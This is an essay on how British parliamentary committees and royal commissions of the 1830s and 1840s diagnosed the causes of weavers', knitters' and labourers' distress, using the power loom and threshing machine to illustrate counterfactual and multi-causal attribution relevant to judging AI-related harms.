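# How official inquiries get the causes of technological harm wrong, and what AI investigators can learn

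## What an inquiry into causes has to establish

Between 1832 and 1845 the British Parliament and government held official inquiries into poverty among three groups of working people: hand-loom weavers, who wove cloth at home; framework knitters, who made stockings on rented machines; and farm labourers, who relied largely on threshing corn for winter work. Machinery was one of several possible causes of the distress in each trade. Others included the duty on imported corn and the way parishes paid out poor relief. Several of the men who wrote the reports reached a multi-causal diagnosis, meaning a finding that a harm has several causes, whether or not anyone states how much each one contributed or how they were connected.

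Some of these inquiries named the machine plainly and made their mistakes elsewhere, so whether officials overlooked it has to be checked case by case. Accident boards now publish a formal "probable cause" after a crash, and governments, companies and researchers are trying to decide which harms and lost jobs to attribute to artificial intelligence (AI). They face much the same difficulty as the commissioners of the 1830s, because the harm has several causes and a new machine may be one of them.

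### Three trades and their machines

A hand-loom weaver passed a shuttle carrying the cross-thread back and forth through threads stretched along a wooden loom. Most weavers worked at home or in a small shop for a manufacturer who supplied the yarn and paid them by the length of cloth, not by time. The trade had boomed from about 1795 to 1805, and estimates from the 1830s put the number of weavers in the United Kingdom at around 400,000. The machine at issue, the power loom, made the same motions by water or steam power, in factories rather than in weavers' homes. If it harmed hand-loom weavers, it did so indirectly, by making cloth cheaper and so lowering what a manufacturer would pay for weaving a piece by hand.

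Framework knitting is a stranger case, because the machine was old and the knitters worked it themselves. William Lee invented the knitting frame in 1589. It made stockings much faster than needles could, but it was expensive. According to Knitting Together's *The Foundation of the Knitting Industry*, a frame in the 1660s could cost £20 to £30, more than a worker earned in a year. That helps to explain why so many knitters rented their frames, paying the owners weekly. By 1844 the trade covered some 240 parishes in an area about seventy miles by forty-five, according to Higgens's *The Framework Knitters of Derbyshire* (1951). Most frames stood in knitters' houses or in attached shops, and the local history group Barrow upon Soar Heritage notes that power came late to the industry. Suspicion in this trade therefore fell less on a rival machine than on the terms for using the frames.

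Threshing separates grain from its husk. Labourers did it by beating cut corn on a barn floor with a flail, a stick hinged to a longer handle, and the work lasted for months. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), a study of the riots that swept the English countryside in 1830, cites an estimate that threshing supplied up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. It also quotes a landowner from Canterbury whose parish had no threshing machines. At least fifteen men would find threshing work in the parish's twenty-three barns until May. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786. It multiplied output per worker by about five when driven by horses and by about ten when driven by water, and it spread faster after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. Farmers ran it with horses, women and boys, so it created no better jobs for the men who had threshed by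 hand.

### Who asked, and who answered

A select committee is a group of members of Parliament appointed to take evidence on a question and report to the House. The member who moved for a committee normally nominated its members. By the early 1840s, Commons rules limited most committees to fifteen members, and five were usually enough to do business. The House could give a committee power to "send for persons, papers, and records", and a witness who ignored the chairman's summons risked arrest. A shorthand writer took down the questions and answers, which the House could print with the report. The evidence a committee heard depended greatly on which members did the work. John Maxwell, who chaired the weavers' committee of 1834 and 1835, and his ally John Fielden called witnesses who sympathised with the weavers.

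A royal commission is a group of people, usually not sitting as politicians, appointed to investigate a subject for the government and report in public. Collinge (1984) explains in *Office-Holders in Modern Britain* that until 1854 the Home Secretary was responsible for appointing all commissions on English and Welsh subjects. Most commissioners in this period served without pay. On a few large inquiries, assistant commissioners travelled to collect evidence, each in one district, but they had no part in drafting the report. Most of the men who visited the weavers in their cottages therefore did not decide why the weavers were poor.

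None of these commissions was simply asked to find causes. According to *List of commissions and officials* (Collinge, 1984), the government told the Poor Law Commission in 1832 to examine how the laws for the relief of the poor worked in practice and to suggest improvements, so its instructions already treated those laws as a possible cause. The commission began with eight commissioners and had at least twenty-five assistants by January 1833. The four commissioners on hand-loom weavers, appointed in September 1837, had to look into the condition of the unemployed weavers and report whether any measures could relieve them. They had nine assistants, and their report came out in February 1841. In February 1844 the government appointed one man, Richard Muggeridge, to investigate the knitters after complaints about truck, the payment of wages in goods. Collinge gives his main task as finding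 out how employers paid wages in Leicestershire, Nottinghamshire and Derbyshire, though he also had to examine the knitters' general condition. He reported a year later.

Victoria came to the throne in June 1837, after the weavers' committees and the Poor Law Commission had finished. But they belong to the same practice as the inquiries of her reign, and some people worked on more than one inquiry. Nassau Senior, an economist, took the leading role on the Poor Law Commission and then sat on the commission for hand-loom weavers. Muggeridge was an assistant commissioner on the weavers' inquiry before he took on the inquiry into the knitters.

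Commissions had weaker powers over witnesses than committees did. The government often told them to summon people and hear evidence on oath, but *Vulnerable Populations, Social Investigations, and Epistemic Justice in Early Victorian Britain* (Frankel, 2017) finds little legal basis for either power. Parliament supplied one only in 1921. Each assistant commissioner worked out his own method. Jelinger Symons, in the south of Scotland, held open "courts of inquiry" in the larger towns, summoned the employers himself and let the weavers choose their own spokesmen. At first he let each side question the other's witnesses, but he stopped within a day or two because of the interruptions. J. D. Harding, in eastern Scotland, heard the manufacturers first so that the weavers could reply. William Miles, in the south-west of England, met the parties separately because he had found that joint meetings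 produced irritation and very little information.

These are reasonable solutions to a real problem, but they mean that evidence from two districts may differ because the methods differed. The instructions from London are more worrying, because they suggest that someone there thought he knew the answer, at least in outline, before the evidence was in. The commissioners told their assistants to hear every complaint and examine every plan for relief, but also gave them the duty, in words Frankel quotes, "of clearly explaining to [the weavers] their errors", and of teaching them what their condition really depended on.

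Critics said so at the time. In 1833 the radical journalist William Cobbett accused the Poor Law commissioners of gathering "a parcel of stories from the people, picked out for the purpose". Joshua Toulmin Smith, who attacked the whole system of commissions in 1849, complained that they took evidence in secret and published what they liked, whereas political rivals on a committee would at least confront one another with contrary testimony. He was partly right, though Maxwell's committee shows that a committee could be one-sided too. But the Poor Law commissioners did print their assistants' reports and the other appendices along with their own conclusions, which is largely why historians can now check those conclusions against the evidence.

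A committee reported to the House that had appointed it, while a commission reported to the Crown, and a minister laid its report before Parliament. Neither body could change the law. The Poor Law report led to an Act within months, but many others led to little, and Frankel notes that contemporaries often mocked inquiries as a way of putting off action.

### Four ways to be wrong

Suppose a commissioner concludes that threshing machines, enclosure and the poor laws together impoverished a village. (Enclosure converted common land, where labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep, into private holdings.) He could be wrong in several ways. He may have blamed something that did no harm, or missed something that did. He may have identified the right causes but misjudged how much each contributed. He may have misunderstood how the causes were connected. Or he may recommend a remedy that would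 not work.

The choice of remedy depends less on the inquiry's other findings than it seems to. Someone could correctly conclude that the power loom ruined the hand-loom weavers but still be wrong that a tax on power looms would save them. A scheme to train weavers' children for other trades might also do a lot of good without addressing the cause.

To find out whether something was a cause, investigators can use the counterfactual test: they ask what would have happened to the same people had that one cause been absent. Nobody can observe the answer directly, so they look for stand-ins. Caprettini and Voth compared parishes across England and Wales and found that the chance of a riot in 1830–32 was 13.6 percent where there was no sign of threshing machines and 26.1 percent where the machines had spread. The gap alone does not settle the matter. Parishes with machines may have been different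 in other ways, and farmers who feared trouble may have put off buying one, which would make the machine look more innocent than it was. The two economists therefore used differences in soil, which affected whether a machine would pay and which no riot could alter, and the link held. (What they tested was a cause of riots, which is not quite the same thing as a cause of poverty.)

An intermediate cause is a step through which an earlier cause acts. In 1834, winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher in parishes where threshing machines had spread than in other parishes, while summer unemployment hardly differed. This is what we would expect if the machines caused harm by taking away winter work. A commissioner who listed "machines" and "want of winter employment" as separate causes would be counting one chain of events twice. If he listed only the want of employment, he would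 name a real cause but leave out the earlier cause that produced it.

An amplifying condition makes another cause do more harm than it would alone. Enclosure seems to have worked this way. Caprettini and Voth found a strong link between machines and riots in parishes where enclosure was above the median, and a markedly weaker one in parishes below it. Their explanation is that labourers without common land had nothing else to live on when they lost their threshing work. They call this part of their work suggestive, because the soil method lost its statistical power once they divided the sample and they had to use simpler comparisons.

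Amplification makes it hard to say how much each cause mattered. The figures below, invented to keep the arithmetic easy, give a labourer's weekly earnings in shillings (s.) under four sets of conditions.

| Conditions (invented) | Weekly earnings | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither machine nor enclosure | 10s. | none |
| Machine alone | 8s. | 2s. |
| Enclosure alone | 9s. | 1s. |
| Machine and enclosure | 4s. | 6s. |

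A man can bear losing either his threshing work or his cow, because he can fall back on the other. If he loses both, he has to take whatever a farmer offers him, and his loss is 6s., twice the 3s. we would get by adding the separate losses of 2s. and 1s.

Without the machine, the labourer earning 4s. would earn 9s., so the counterfactual test attributes 5s. of his loss, or 83 percent, to the machine. Without the enclosure he would earn 8s., so the test attributes 4s., or 67 percent, to enclosure. Together these come to 9s., or 150 percent of the 6s. he lost. The total is too high because 3s. of the loss occurs only when both causes are present, so removing either one restores it and the test counts it twice.

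One could make the shares add up by assigning to each cause the loss that followed its arrival, but the shares would then depend on which cause came first. If enclosure came first, it cost 1s. and the machine cost 5s. If the machine came first, it cost 2s. and enclosure cost 4s. The machine's share of the loss is 83 percent in the first case and 33 percent in the second. An inquiry that starts its comparison just before the latest change will therefore tend to blame that change. Averaging the two orders gives 3s. 6d. for the machine and 2s. 6d. for enclosure. These add up to 6s., but neither is the amount a labourer would get back if Parliament removed that cause alone.

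So a table of percentage shares can mislead even when every cause in it is real. The four earnings figures contain more information than any division of blame calculated from them, and they also help in choosing a remedy. A government able to reverse only one of the changes would want to compare earnings of 5s. with earnings of 4s., and then compare the cost of each reversal.

The test can also fail the other way. If the invented figures were changed so that earnings fell to 4s. with the machine, with enclosure, or with both, removing only one would restore nothing. An investigator who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither did any harm. He would have to remove both together to see the harm.

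No commissioner of the 1830s had a table like this for a real village. To judge what he wrote, we therefore have to compare four things: what the government or the House asked him to find out, what evidence he had, what he concluded from it, and what later evidence shows about the same people. It would be unfair to fault a commissioner in 1833 for not running a regression on several thousand parishes, because he couldn't have done so. But he could have asked how many men threshed through the winter in a parish with a machine and how many did in the parish next door.

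## The hand-loom weavers' committees of 1834 and 1835

The weavers had been asking Parliament for help since at least 1808. In 1811 petitions came from Manchester, Bolton, Paisley and the surrounding country, and the House appointed a committee. The committee's short report appears in Hansard, the printed record of parliamentary debates, as *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*. The members accepted that the distress was great and attributed it to "circumstances which have caused the sale of cotton goods to decline", which left less work available. They did not say what those circumstances were, so they had identified an intermediate cause at best.

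Most of the report is an argument against doing anything. The members thought that interfering with wages or labour-saving machines would violate personal liberty and soon make the distress worse, and they objected even more strongly to grants of money. They would have had the same reasons for refusing whatever they had blamed for the distress, whether war, fashion or a machine. A committee of 1808 had already unanimously rejected a minimum wage, although a witness told it that the leading manufacturers of Bolton generally wanted one, according to a footnote in *The Industrial Revolution*.

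The next diagnosis, made in 1827 by the Select Committee on Emigration, was much better. *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry* plainly named the power loom as a cause of distress in the cotton districts. It explained that power looms had been putting weavers out of work for some time, but the cotton trade was growing so fast that it absorbed nearly all of them. When trade slackened, the weavers faced lower demand for cloth and a faster way of making it at the same time. The slump was therefore an amplifying condition. The committee came close to a counterfactual test when it asked what would happen if the slump ended, and it saw "little hope that any revival of trade" would bring back the weavers' employment.

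The committee believed that other trades were full, so it proposed that the weavers emigrate. A relief charity offered £25,000 if someone else would provide £50,000, and the committee estimated that the full £75,000 would settle over 1,200 families in North America, at about £62 a family. That meant six or seven thousand people, including children, from a trade of some 400,000 weavers. The committee's forecast was only half right. Pay had not recovered by 1834, but work had returned. W. D. Gillon, an MP who supported the weavers, was by then saying that every weaver could find work for fifteen or sixteen hours a day.

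### How Maxwell got his committee

On 5 March 1834, as Hansard records, the economist Robert Torrens presented three petitions from Bolton. Ten thousand people had signed one, the magistrates and clergy another, and forty-five manufacturers the third. The petitioners asked for a select committee and suggested local boards to regulate wages, or any other method that would give relief. Supporters called these "boards of trade", though they were unrelated to the government department of that name. Sir Daniel Sandford, the Member for Paisley, later said he wanted masters and workmen to sit on the boards together, with some outsiders to settle disagreements, and to adjust the lowest rate of pay as demand for cloth changed.

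Maxwell moved for the committee on 15 May. Charles Poulett Thomson, who spoke for the government on trade, thought it would only raise hopes that Parliament could not meet, and fewer than fifty Members were present, so the House adjourned the debate. When the debate resumed, Maxwell won by 70 votes to 42, according to Hansard. Some of his supporters did not expect the inquiry to find a remedy. One of them, Richards, wanted to use it to explain to the weavers "how just the principles were on which the present system was based". Torrens doubted that wage boards would work but said he was open to conviction. He also argued that a country made richer by new machinery owed some form of assistance to the people it had ruined.

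When the House debated the results, Lord Dudley Stuart defended the weavers' plan by saying that only two witnesses had opposed its principle. That is weak evidence, because Maxwell and his allies chose the witnesses and even called one another. Adolf Held, in *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands* (1881), reprinted the minutes in which Maxwell, from the chair, invited John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer and committee member, to give evidence. Fielden produced a draft Act of Parliament. Thomson complained that the questions should have been shorter and the answers longer, and some questions were certainly leading. A Paisley witness said that the weavers had a few firm friends among the manufacturers and very few strenuous opponents, while most "do not attend much to these things". In a passage Held also reprinted, the questioner soon turned this into the statement that only a few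 were absolutely opposed.

But the sceptics had helped to make the committee one-sided. In March 1835, when the House reappointed it, Alexander Baring admitted in a speech reported in Hansard that he had been a member in 1834 but had not attended, because he thought little or nothing could be done. John Bowring, a free trader who did attend, said that twenty-five of the sixty-seven members were present when the committee adopted its final report. Fifteen voted for it and ten against, so fewer than a quarter of the members had expressly supported it.

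### How many people were in distress?

Members used very different numbers in these debates, and they often changed what they were counting.

| Speaker | Date | Number | Whom he was counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillon | March 1834 | 500,000 | people dependent on the hand loom |
| Cobbett | March 1834 | 600,000 | people in the same state of distress |
| Maxwell | May 1834 | 500,000 | hand-loom weavers |
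| Fleetwood | 1834 | 800,000 | people in the greatest distress |
| Baring | March 1835 | 80,000 | people employed in the trade |
| Stuart | July 1835 | 800,000 | people who earned their living by weaving |
| Maxwell | July 1835 | 1,000,000 | people whose interests the question involved |

Gillon took his figure of half a million from a committee of the previous session, and he meant everyone the looms supported. According to Hansard, Maxwell used the same figure ten weeks later for the weavers alone. Baring's figure of 80,000 may be a slip, or he may have meant the petitioners, as the next speaker assumed.

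According to Hansard, Fielden quoted a survey to the House in December 1837 in which visitors in Manchester had found 3,274 people living on the earnings of 1,740 looms, or about 1.9 people per loom. If the United Kingdom had 400,000 weavers with one loom each, and the Manchester ratio held elsewhere, the looms would have supported about 750,000 people. So 800,000 is believable as a count of weavers and their families, but much too high for weavers alone. Half a million would be too low for weavers and their families, and somewhat high for weavers alone.

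The same confusion affected the evidence on pay. Clay, who opposed the minimum wage, said that a weaver and his family could earn about 25 shillings a week, more than a farm labourer earned. Emerson Tennent, who represented Belfast, said that weavers there earned from 3 shillings 10 pence to 6 shillings, even with the whole family working. The two men may have been describing different cloths and towns. Nobody could tell how poor the weavers were without knowing how many people worked for each sum and how many lived on it.

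### The five causes

Thomson read out the committee's explanation on 28 July 1835. According to Hansard, he said that its report assigned five causes to the distress:

- the increase of machinery;
- the oppressive taxes that the war had occasioned;
- the heavier burden of those taxes after changes to the currency in 1816, 1826 and 1829;
- the export of British yarn, and the competition that this created;
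- the competition that arose from low profits.

Thomson had opposed the committee from the start, so his summary should be read with some caution. But Bowring, who had sat on the committee, spoke after him and did not correct the list. Nor did William Williams, who told Thomson he had completely mistaken the bill's purpose.

All of these explanations had been offered before the committee heard its first witness. In the debate on the Bolton petitions, Maxwell had blamed machinery, taxation, the shortage of money, reckless competition, Irish immigration and the discharge of soldiers and sailors. Another Member, Hardy, had blamed the export of yarn. The list could still be right, but its similarity to these earlier explanations suggests that three large volumes of evidence had done little to shorten it. Thomson also did not say how much each cause mattered or how the causes were connected.

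Two of the items are connected, because the currency changes made the war taxes heavier. The wars with France had left a large debt, and taxes on ordinary goods helped to pay the interest. Parliament then tied the pound to gold and withdrew small banknotes. As prices fell, a tax fixed in pounds took more labour or goods to pay.

Taxes alone do not explain the weavers' decline well, because everyone paid them. Gillon himself asked why a tailor or shoemaker with only occasional work was paid at five times the weaver's rate. One weaver told the committee that he had earned 26s. or 27s. a week in 1797, enough for 281 pounds of flour. In 1834 he earned 5s. 6d., enough for 81 pounds. His money wage had fallen by about 79 percent, but the flour it bought had fallen by only 71 percent because flour had become cheaper. The price of bread therefore cannot explain his loss, which came from a fall in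 what manufacturers paid him.

Maxwell did connect taxes to that cut. In May 1834 he said that one person at a power loom did the work of three hand-loom weavers. The price of hand-woven cloth therefore had to cover the taxed food of three people, he argued, while the price of power-loom cloth had to cover that of only one, which gave the machine an advantage of two-thirds of the tax. This makes taxation an amplifying condition, because it would have widened the power loom's lead. But a power loom that let one worker replace three would have had a large lead even without taxes.

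The argument about yarn was that foreign weavers bought British yarn, wove it cheaply, and were further protected by their governments' taxes on British cloth. Gillon replied that prices abroad usually fell because British goods had arrived. A fair test would compare the pay of weavers whose cloth was exported with that of weavers whose cloth was sold only at home.

The weavers' two leading advocates disagreed about the power loom. Fielden told the House twice in 1834 that power looms had not caused the distress, and he blamed competition at home. Bowring voted against the report and thought the Corn Laws a permanent cause of low wages, but he said that no other invention affected the hand-loom weaver as directly as the power loom. On this question Bowring, who opposed the bill, was closer to the truth than Fielden, who drafted it. An unweighted list of causes may have suited a committee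 whose members disagreed this much, since each of them could find his own explanation in it.

### Was competition a separate cause?

Fielden's view is still worth considering, because competition among manufacturers could reduce wages even without machinery. Held reprinted a petition from about 1808, when power looms were still rare, in which weavers attributed the fall in their pay chiefly to the "competition or rivalship of the master manufacturers". They had lost nearly half their wages but saw no drop in the demand for goods.

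Maxwell gave a more recent example, in which the price for weaving an ell of cloth (a little over a yard) fell from 7d. to 3½d. in ten or twelve days after manufacturers began to undersell one another. Buyers then held off because they could not tell how much further the price would drop. No machine could have spread fast enough to cause such a fall. Gillon also noticed that when pay recovered a little in 1833 and 1834, weavers of fine cloth and those in Glasgow, close to their employers, gained about 12 percent. Those in country places gained no more than 6 percent, and a correspondent in remote Biggar reported no rise at all. He thought that scattered weavers could neither learn the going rate nor combine to demand it. The comparison is loose because he did not separate the effect of distance from that of the kind of cloth, but it suggests a cause other than the loom.

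There is good evidence on the other side, much of it from Maxwell. He said that the power loom made coarse cloth cheaply, so the weavers of coarse cloth tried to move into the finer branches. Those branches became overcrowded, and speculators could then find people desperate enough to work for very little. In this account, competition is an intermediate cause through which a machine that could weave only coarse cloth lowered the pay of people who wove fine muslin. Low profits could also be an intermediate cause, if cheap machine-made cloth had lowered the price at which everyone had to sell.

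Manufacturers were competing before the power loom, but by 1834 the power loom had probably made that competition much worse. Competition was therefore partly a separate cause of the damage and partly a way the power loom caused it. A list that names both causes doesn't show how much of the damage would remain if manufacturers stopped undercutting one another. The committee needed to know that before it recommended a minimum wage.

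### What a minimum wage could have done

Thomson asked how a minimum wage could remedy any of the five causes. He was right to doubt that it could remedy machinery, taxes, the currency or yarn, but he dismissed competition too quickly. If one manufacturer cuts pay and sells below his rivals, they have to follow him even if they would rather not. A legal minimum would stop the first manufacturer without requiring anyone to act against his own interest.

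That was roughly the supporters' answer. Gillon said that the bill was only meant as "a palliative of the evil", and that the real cure was to reform taxation and reduce the debt. The bill would let the respectable employers set wages instead of the worst ones. This is a good kind of argument, since a weaver with another shilling a week is better off even if every power loom stays in place. But it still needs evidence that he would get the shilling and keep his work.

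In his 1834 draft, Fielden explained how he would set a minimum wage. Parish officers would find out what the largest manufacturers of each kind of cloth paid, counting only as many firms as it took to make half the local output. In the part of the draft that Held reprinted, the government would then take the better-paying majority of those firms and average their wages. That average would be the lowest lawful wage in the parish for three months, after which the government would repeat the process. Weavers could buy a printed list of the rates.

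Suppose, with invented figures, that five firms make half the muslin in a township and pay 7s., 6s. 6d., 6s., 5s. 6d. and 5s. for weaving a piece. The three highest-paying firms average 6s. 6d., which becomes the minimum. If the top firm still pays 7s. and the other four pay the minimum, the next average is 6s. 8d. No firm that obeyed the law could report less than the existing minimum, so the minimum could fall only if wages slipped between one list and the next. Sandford had promised a minimum that would follow demand in both directions, but Fielden's calculation would have pushed it up even while the price of cloth was falling.

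Bowring also objected that each district would have its own legal rate, so work could move to the cheaper districts. Two or three manufacturers might also agree to lower the rate. The draft allowed this at the outset, because where two firms made half of a type of cloth, their average became the legal rate for everyone. His main objection was that raising the price of hand weaving would give "a new premium to the power-loom". This was a serious danger for coarse cloth, which the power loom could already make, and a smaller one for fine cloth. The supporters needed to show how much the price would rise in each branch of the trade and how many customers would leave.

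Both sides had examples. In Paisley the manufacturers had kept a voluntary table of prices since 1829. In evidence Held reprinted, a witness told the committee in 1834 that nobody had disputed an attempt to pay below the table for trimmings. Ten manufacturers of gauze and shawls had at first refused to adopt the table but later joined. In another passage in Held, the same witness said the table's weakness was that "there is nothing to bind the manufacturers" who saw no advantage in it. Bowring answered with the example of Spitalfields in London, where the law had once fixed silk weavers' wages. Weaving a piece of bandanas there had cost from 4s. 8d. to 5s. 3d., compared with 3s. to 3s. 6d. in Manchester, and much of the trade had left.

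Sandford objected that magistrates who might know nothing of silk had set the Spitalfields rates, whereas his boards would consist largely of people in the trade. The distinction is fair, but it does not address the gap between one town's price and another's. Paisley's success with trimmings and silk gauze is also weak evidence about plain cotton in Bolton, where the weavers competed directly with the power loom.

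### The vote

On 28 July 1835 Maxwell asked the Commons only for leave to introduce the bill. Williams protested that Thomson was opposing it without knowing its contents. Fielden spoke for a long time, but the reporter could not hear him. Bowring, whose weaving constituents in Kilmarnock had petitioned for wage boards, avoided voting by pairing with a supporter of the bill. The House refused leave by 129 votes to 41, so it never examined the clauses.

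Fielden kept asking for a minimum wage. In December 1837 he moved a resolution that attributed the weavers' distress to low wages and heavy taxes on food, and again left out the power loom. Thomson replied that he had opposed the royal commission the House had voted for that summer, but now hoped that its report would "set the question at rest".

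## The Royal Commission on Hand-Loom Weavers and what later evidence shows

Maxwell tried again on 4 July 1837. This time he asked for a royal commission, whose members would visit the weaving districts and, he was certain, come back with a strong case for a law like the one he had proposed. Thomson objected that a committee had already studied the subject for two years and that another inquiry would raise false hopes. The House voted for the commission by 53 to 45. (Hansard for 4 July 1837 lists known supporters as Noes and known opponents as Ayes, so the printer seems to have swapped the headings.)

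The commission was set up during a short slump, but it had to explain a decline that had been going on for decades. In *The Industrial Revolution*, the historian William Cunningham gave the reason for the commission as the American financial panic of 1837, which hurt all the British textile trades. In parts of Manchester, the worst had passed before the inquiry got going. Mark Phillips, one of the town's MPs, told the House in December that one of the town's four districts had 275 families out of work in August but only 76 by the middle of December, according to Hansard. On 22 March 1838, Gillon was still complaining, also in Hansard, that only one investigator had set out and that he had barely started.

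### The commissioners and their reports

The four commissioners were Nassau Senior, the banker Samuel Jones Loyd, William Edward Hickson and John Leslie. A badly paid weaver took nearly four weeks to earn a guinea (21s.). Each of the commissioners' assistants received that much a day for expenses, plus £100 and travelling costs, according to the list of commissions at British History Online.

The government allowed the commissioners five assistants, then five more in June 1838. The commissioners took only four of the second five and used the money saved to send two assistants to the Continent and their secretary, Joseph Fletcher, to the English Midlands. The assistants had 34 pages of printed guidance, *Instructions from the Central Board of the Hand-Loom Weavers' Inquiry Commission*, signed by all four commissioners. Jelinger Symons reported on southern Scotland and then on Switzerland,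 Austria, France and Belgium. Richard Muggeridge covered the linen and cotton trades of Ireland, as well as north-west England, where most of the cotton power looms were.

The Scottish reports came out in 1839 and the others in 1840. Hickson toured most of the weaving districts and published a separate report in 1840. The commission's final report is dated 19 February 1841, more than three and a half years after Maxwell's motion.

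### What they made of the distress

According to Chapman's *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904), the commissioners divided weaving into four kinds: work that needed neither strength nor skill, work that needed only skill, work that needed only strength, and work that needed either both or unusual skill. Weavers in the first group suffered most, and the worst paid sometimes earned as little as 5s. or 6s. a week, while those in the fourth earned 20s. to 28s. Chapman thought these differences explained most of the contradictions between witnesses. The commissioners' classification was an advance on the debates of 1834 and 1835.

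The commission's evidence on the power loom conflicted. At Mottram, near Manchester, Hickson saw 620 power looms working in a single room 125 yards long, and was surprised that anyone still wove cotton by hand. Yet everyone he asked told him there were almost as many cotton hand looms as ever. He concluded, in a passage that Cunningham reprinted in *The Industrial Revolution*, that the power loom "had created for itself a market" nearly large enough to take all its cloth. Demand for hand-woven cotton was therefore almost as high as before.

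But Symons wrote, as *The Industrial Revolution* records, that power looms could make many of the fabrics still woven by hand, and that these were woven by hand only because hand-loom weavers' wages were exceedingly low. If he was right, the weavers had kept their work by accepting less pay, so the survival of hand looms did not prove that power looms had left them unaffected.

The assistant commissioners found too many weavers in almost every branch of the trade. When the power loom reached cotton, many cotton weavers moved to linen, and linen weavers' pay fell before anyone used the machine for linen. Cunningham called this an "indirectly induced competition" in *The Industrial Revolution*. Silk weaving was easy to learn, so people moved into it from similar trades. Irish immigrants competed for work in the west of Scotland, and some soldiers discharged after the wars with France had also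 taken up weaving.

Hickson therefore wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, that the weavers' best friends were people who would help them move into other trades. He also wanted Parliament to abolish the Corn Laws (duties on imported grain) and set up a national system of education. Schooling would at least have helped weavers' children avoid the trade, and Hickson thought the young were already leaving it or earning better wages. He pitied the old most, because they had waited for better times until they were too weak to do anything else.

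The evidence on trade unions was mixed. Linen weavers had gone on strike repeatedly and always failed. Price lists came out in 1829 and 1837, but the masters did not keep to them, and each new list was lower than the last. At Galashiels in southern Scotland, however, the woollen weavers had the power to keep up their pay. One of the Scottish reports, quoted in Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, found no surplus of workers there, and masters who did not want to cut wages because they feared their profits would fall too. The weavers' bargaining power may itself have come from strong demand, since Galashiels made a sought-after cloth that few other places produced.

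Senior included in the final report of 1841 extracts from an unpublished study of trade unions and strikes that he had written about ten years earlier at Lord Melbourne's request. His views on unions therefore rested partly on work he had done before the assistant commissioners visited any weavers.

### Why there was no minimum wage

The commission did not lead to a legal wage for the weavers. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Cunningham attributed this to the influence of laissez-faire, the doctrine that government should leave trade alone. He agreed with the outcome because he thought hand-loom weaving was already doomed and the only useful way to help weavers was to help them leave it.

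Two MPs from the cotton districts had also made practical arguments against a minimum wage in December 1837. Phillips said weavers would be the first to break it, since in a slack market they would offer to work for less rather than wait. Charles Hindley thought a fixed rate would stop manufacturers from giving out any work in bad times. Bowring had earlier warned that a minimum wage would help the power loom, and Symons found evidence for this in fabrics that were still woven by hand only because pay was low.

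Power looms did not threaten every kind of cloth. In 1840 people still doubted that they would ever suit goods that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion, such as Paisley shawls.

Hickson's advice to leave the trade was probably sound, but it was of little use to weavers without money and a job to go to. Some could not spare the few days it took to learn a different kind of weaving, or the 20s. it cost to refit their looms. Whole villages did move into linen weaving, but this helped to overcrowd that trade. Power-loom factories offered men little work, because the first people to work the new looms were nearly all women, with children to assist them. Hindley complained that government agents were also arranging factory contracts for farm labourers while the weavers applied in vain.

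### A weaver's pay as a subtraction

The economic historian Robert Allen, in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016), worked out what weavers earned from the price of the cloth they made. A manufacturer supplied the yarn, sold the cloth and paid the weaver from what remained after his own costs. So:

weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of its yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven in a week

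Allen applied this to a plain cotton made for printing, in pieces 29 yards long. Each inch of it contained 84 cross-threads, so a yard took 84 × 36 = 3,024 passes of the shuttle. A good weaver could send the shuttle across 100 times a minute, but he spent about 35 percent of his time setting up the loom and mending broken threads, which brought his effective speed down to 65. Allen assumed five days' work a week at nine and a half hours a day. In those 47.5 hours the weaver made 65 × 60 × 47.5 = 185,250 passes, enough for 61.26 yards or about 2.11 pieces. (Allen's text has 61.26 yards "per day", but this is a slip for a week, since his yearly total is fifty times as much.)

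Between 1800 and 1814 a piece of this cloth sold for 279d. on average, and its yarn cost 189.27d., leaving 89.73d. for the manufacturer and the weaver. At 2.11 pieces a week, that comes to about 190d., or 15s. 10d. The weaver got less than this because it also had to cover the manufacturer's costs. The manufacturer's own income was a very small part of those costs. For 1815, Allen put that income at £130 a year on 22,500 pieces, or 1.4d. a piece.

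Allen then calculated that the cloth would have cost 249d. if weavers had earned only as much as building labourers, as they had around 1770. At 2.11 pieces a week, the 30d. difference was worth about 5s. 3d. Weavers earned roughly this premium during the boom because machine spinning had produced more cheap yarn than there were people to weave it.

The formula also shows how exposed a weaver was. Yarn took 68 percent of the price of the cloth, and neither the spinner nor the manufacturer had much reason to share a loss with him. If the price of cloth fell by a tenth and nothing else changed, the 190d. a week available to pay him and cover the manufacturer's costs would shrink by about 59d., or nearly a third. In practice yarn became cheaper too, which reduced the loss. But anything that lowered the price of cloth more than the price of yarn, whether a machine or a glut, would hurt the weaver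 much more than the trade as a whole.

Allen gives these average prices only for the boom and shows later years in a chart, so the same calculation cannot be done for a year after the collapse. But a later weekly wage can be converted into a rate per piece. If the weaver who told the committee of 1834 that he earned 5s. 6d. a week had been making this cloth at this speed, he would have been getting 31d. a piece, about a third of what was left for weaver and manufacturer together during the boom.

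### How a slower loom could compete

The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks of Stockport patented in 1803, was much slower than a good hand-loom weaver, according to Allen's speeds, which allow for stoppages. Inventors kept improving power looms for the next half-century.

| Loom | Shuttle passes a minute |
|---|---|
| Good weaver at a hand loom | 65 |
| Horrocks's power loom, 1803 | 35 |
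| The same design, improved, by about 1820 | about 65 |
| After Richard Roberts's patent of 1822 | about 76 |
| Power looms by 1836 | about 100 |
| After Kenworthy and Bullough's improvements of 1842 | about 130 |

A machine running at 35 could still be profitable because factory looms ran for twelve to fourteen hours a day and the women who tended them earned less than hand-loom weavers did during the boom. And in 1803 Thomas Johnson, also of Stockport, patented a machine for "dressing" the lengthwise threads, which means coating them with flour paste to strengthen them. Weavers had been stopping their looms to do this. With the dressing done in advance, one woman and an assistant could mind two looms.

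Two looms at 35 passes a minute each make 70 passes a minute, slightly more than one man's 65. If the factory ran twelve hours a day, six days a week, the woman's two looms would make about 1.6 times as much cloth in a week as he did.

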